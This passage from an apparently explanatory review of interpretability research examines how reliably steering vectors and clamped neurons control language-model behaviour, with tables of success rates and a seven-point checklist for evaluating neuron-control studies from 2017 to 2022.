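| Strength of the vector | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, other language | FineWeb, Chinese | FineWeb, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted difference of means | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
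| Adaptive, using basins | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token, chosen in hindsight | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's headline gains of 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens are relative changes. On FineWeb, a collection of web text, they amount to 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points over a single tuned strength. On Wikipedia, the gains were 1 point or less. Tuning a single strength produced most of the improvement. The last row shows that the best strength varies considerably between tokens, and the basins account for only part of this. The experiment counted single tokens, so it doesn't show which strengths produce readable text.

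Finlayson and colleagues did not set individual neurons. If the same basins affect single-neuron changes, a modest change to one neuron may fade within a few layers. A larger change won't necessarily help, because most of it points away from the intended property and may move the state into the wrong basin or out of all of them. That would fit the results for the "bird" expert units, where clamping too few did not produce a bird and clamping too many broke the text.

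### Are steering vectors more reliable?

A steering vector can avoid the poor direction of a single neuron, but its average effect can hide many failures. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied the chat version of Llama-2-7B using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. For each set, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. On each test question, they measured how much steering changed the desired answer's score minus the other answer's score.

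The average effect was positive, but about a third of the questions moved in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had reported similar variation across 40 datasets. The amount of variation was correlated between models, so part of the problem seems to come from the data or the behaviour rather than a particular model.

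Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the activation differences for individual training examples pointed in similar directions. When the directions vary, the average difference may not represent the behaviour well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that needing many examples to get a stable vector is a warning sign that a behaviour is hard to steer. For behaviours that are easy to steer, a vector computed from a small sample already resembles the one computed from 500 examples, while other behaviours need more data.

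The effect of steering also depends on which activations are used to build the vector. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tried to make three models mention a given subject, adopt a style, refuse requests or write nonsense. They varied only the text and tokens they took activations from, and kept the methods for computing and adding vectors the same. Another model judged the results, and an output counted as a success only if it had the desired property and was still readable.

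| Text that supplied the activations | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer alone | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Answers that displayed the desired behaviour were the worst source of vectors. Ye and colleagues argue that a useful vector captures the model's state when it is about to produce a behaviour, which differs from its state after the behaviour has appeared in the text. They tested this with tasks such as giving the opposite of "big", where activations recorded just before the answer "small" produced much better vectors than activations from text that already included it.

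Source activations also contain information about the question and the format. Subtracting the activations for the same final question without the instruction or examples raised the success rate of averaged vectors in Gemma-2-9B from 28.8% to 86.3%. The usual method of subtracting activations for examples that lacked the behaviour reached 60.1%. These percentages come from the best layers and strengths found in a search, so a setting chosen in advance would probably do worse. But taking activations from the last token of the prompt still worked better than averaging them over the answer when the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another.

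Ye and colleagues did not test neurons, but their result raises the question of whether clamped values would work better if they were recorded just before the concept appears. Suau and colleagues took their values from peaks in sentences that contained the concept, and nobody appears to have tested the earlier values.

### What a test of neuron control should report

A sound test needs seven results:

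- **Success rate against no intervention.** The unmodified model may already produce the desired property in some cases.
- **Success rate against random neurons.** The random neurons should change the hidden state by a similar amount, or the comparison is too easy.
- **Fluency.** A model can score well on the target property by repeating one word.
- **Unrelated properties.** These should include close relatives of the target, such as factual gender in a test of stereotypes.
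- **Several intervention sizes.** A single size may be too small to have an effect or large enough to break the text.
- **Held-out inputs.** The test should use inputs that played no part in choosing the neurons or their values, and report how many moved in the wrong direction.
- **Prompting.** If an instruction or an edit to the input works better, setting neurons may still help to explain the model but has less practical value.

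The table compares the four main studies of neurons from 2017 to 2022 with this list.

| Test | Sentiment unit (Radford and colleagues) | Translation (Bau and colleagues) | Mediation (Vig and colleagues) | Expert units (Suau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | No | Success rates without a baseline | Yes, for the next word | Yes |
| Random neurons | No | No | Measured every neuron singly | On two openings |
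| Fluency | Samples only | BLEU only | No text generated | Perplexity |
| Unrelated properties | No | No | No | No |
| Several sizes | Two values | Yes | One value, varying numbers of neurons | One value, varying numbers of units |
| Held-out inputs | New text, but only ten samples | None described | None described | Yes |
| Prompting or editing the input | No | No | Yes, by changing the profession | No |

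The LSTM translation models could not follow instructions, so the equivalent of prompting would have been to change the tense of the English verb.

None of the four studies measured unrelated properties separately, although their designs would have allowed it. For example, Bau and colleagues could have used their tagging program to check whether a verb with a new tense kept its number. Vig and colleagues could have applied the same replacements to sentences about "mother" and "father".
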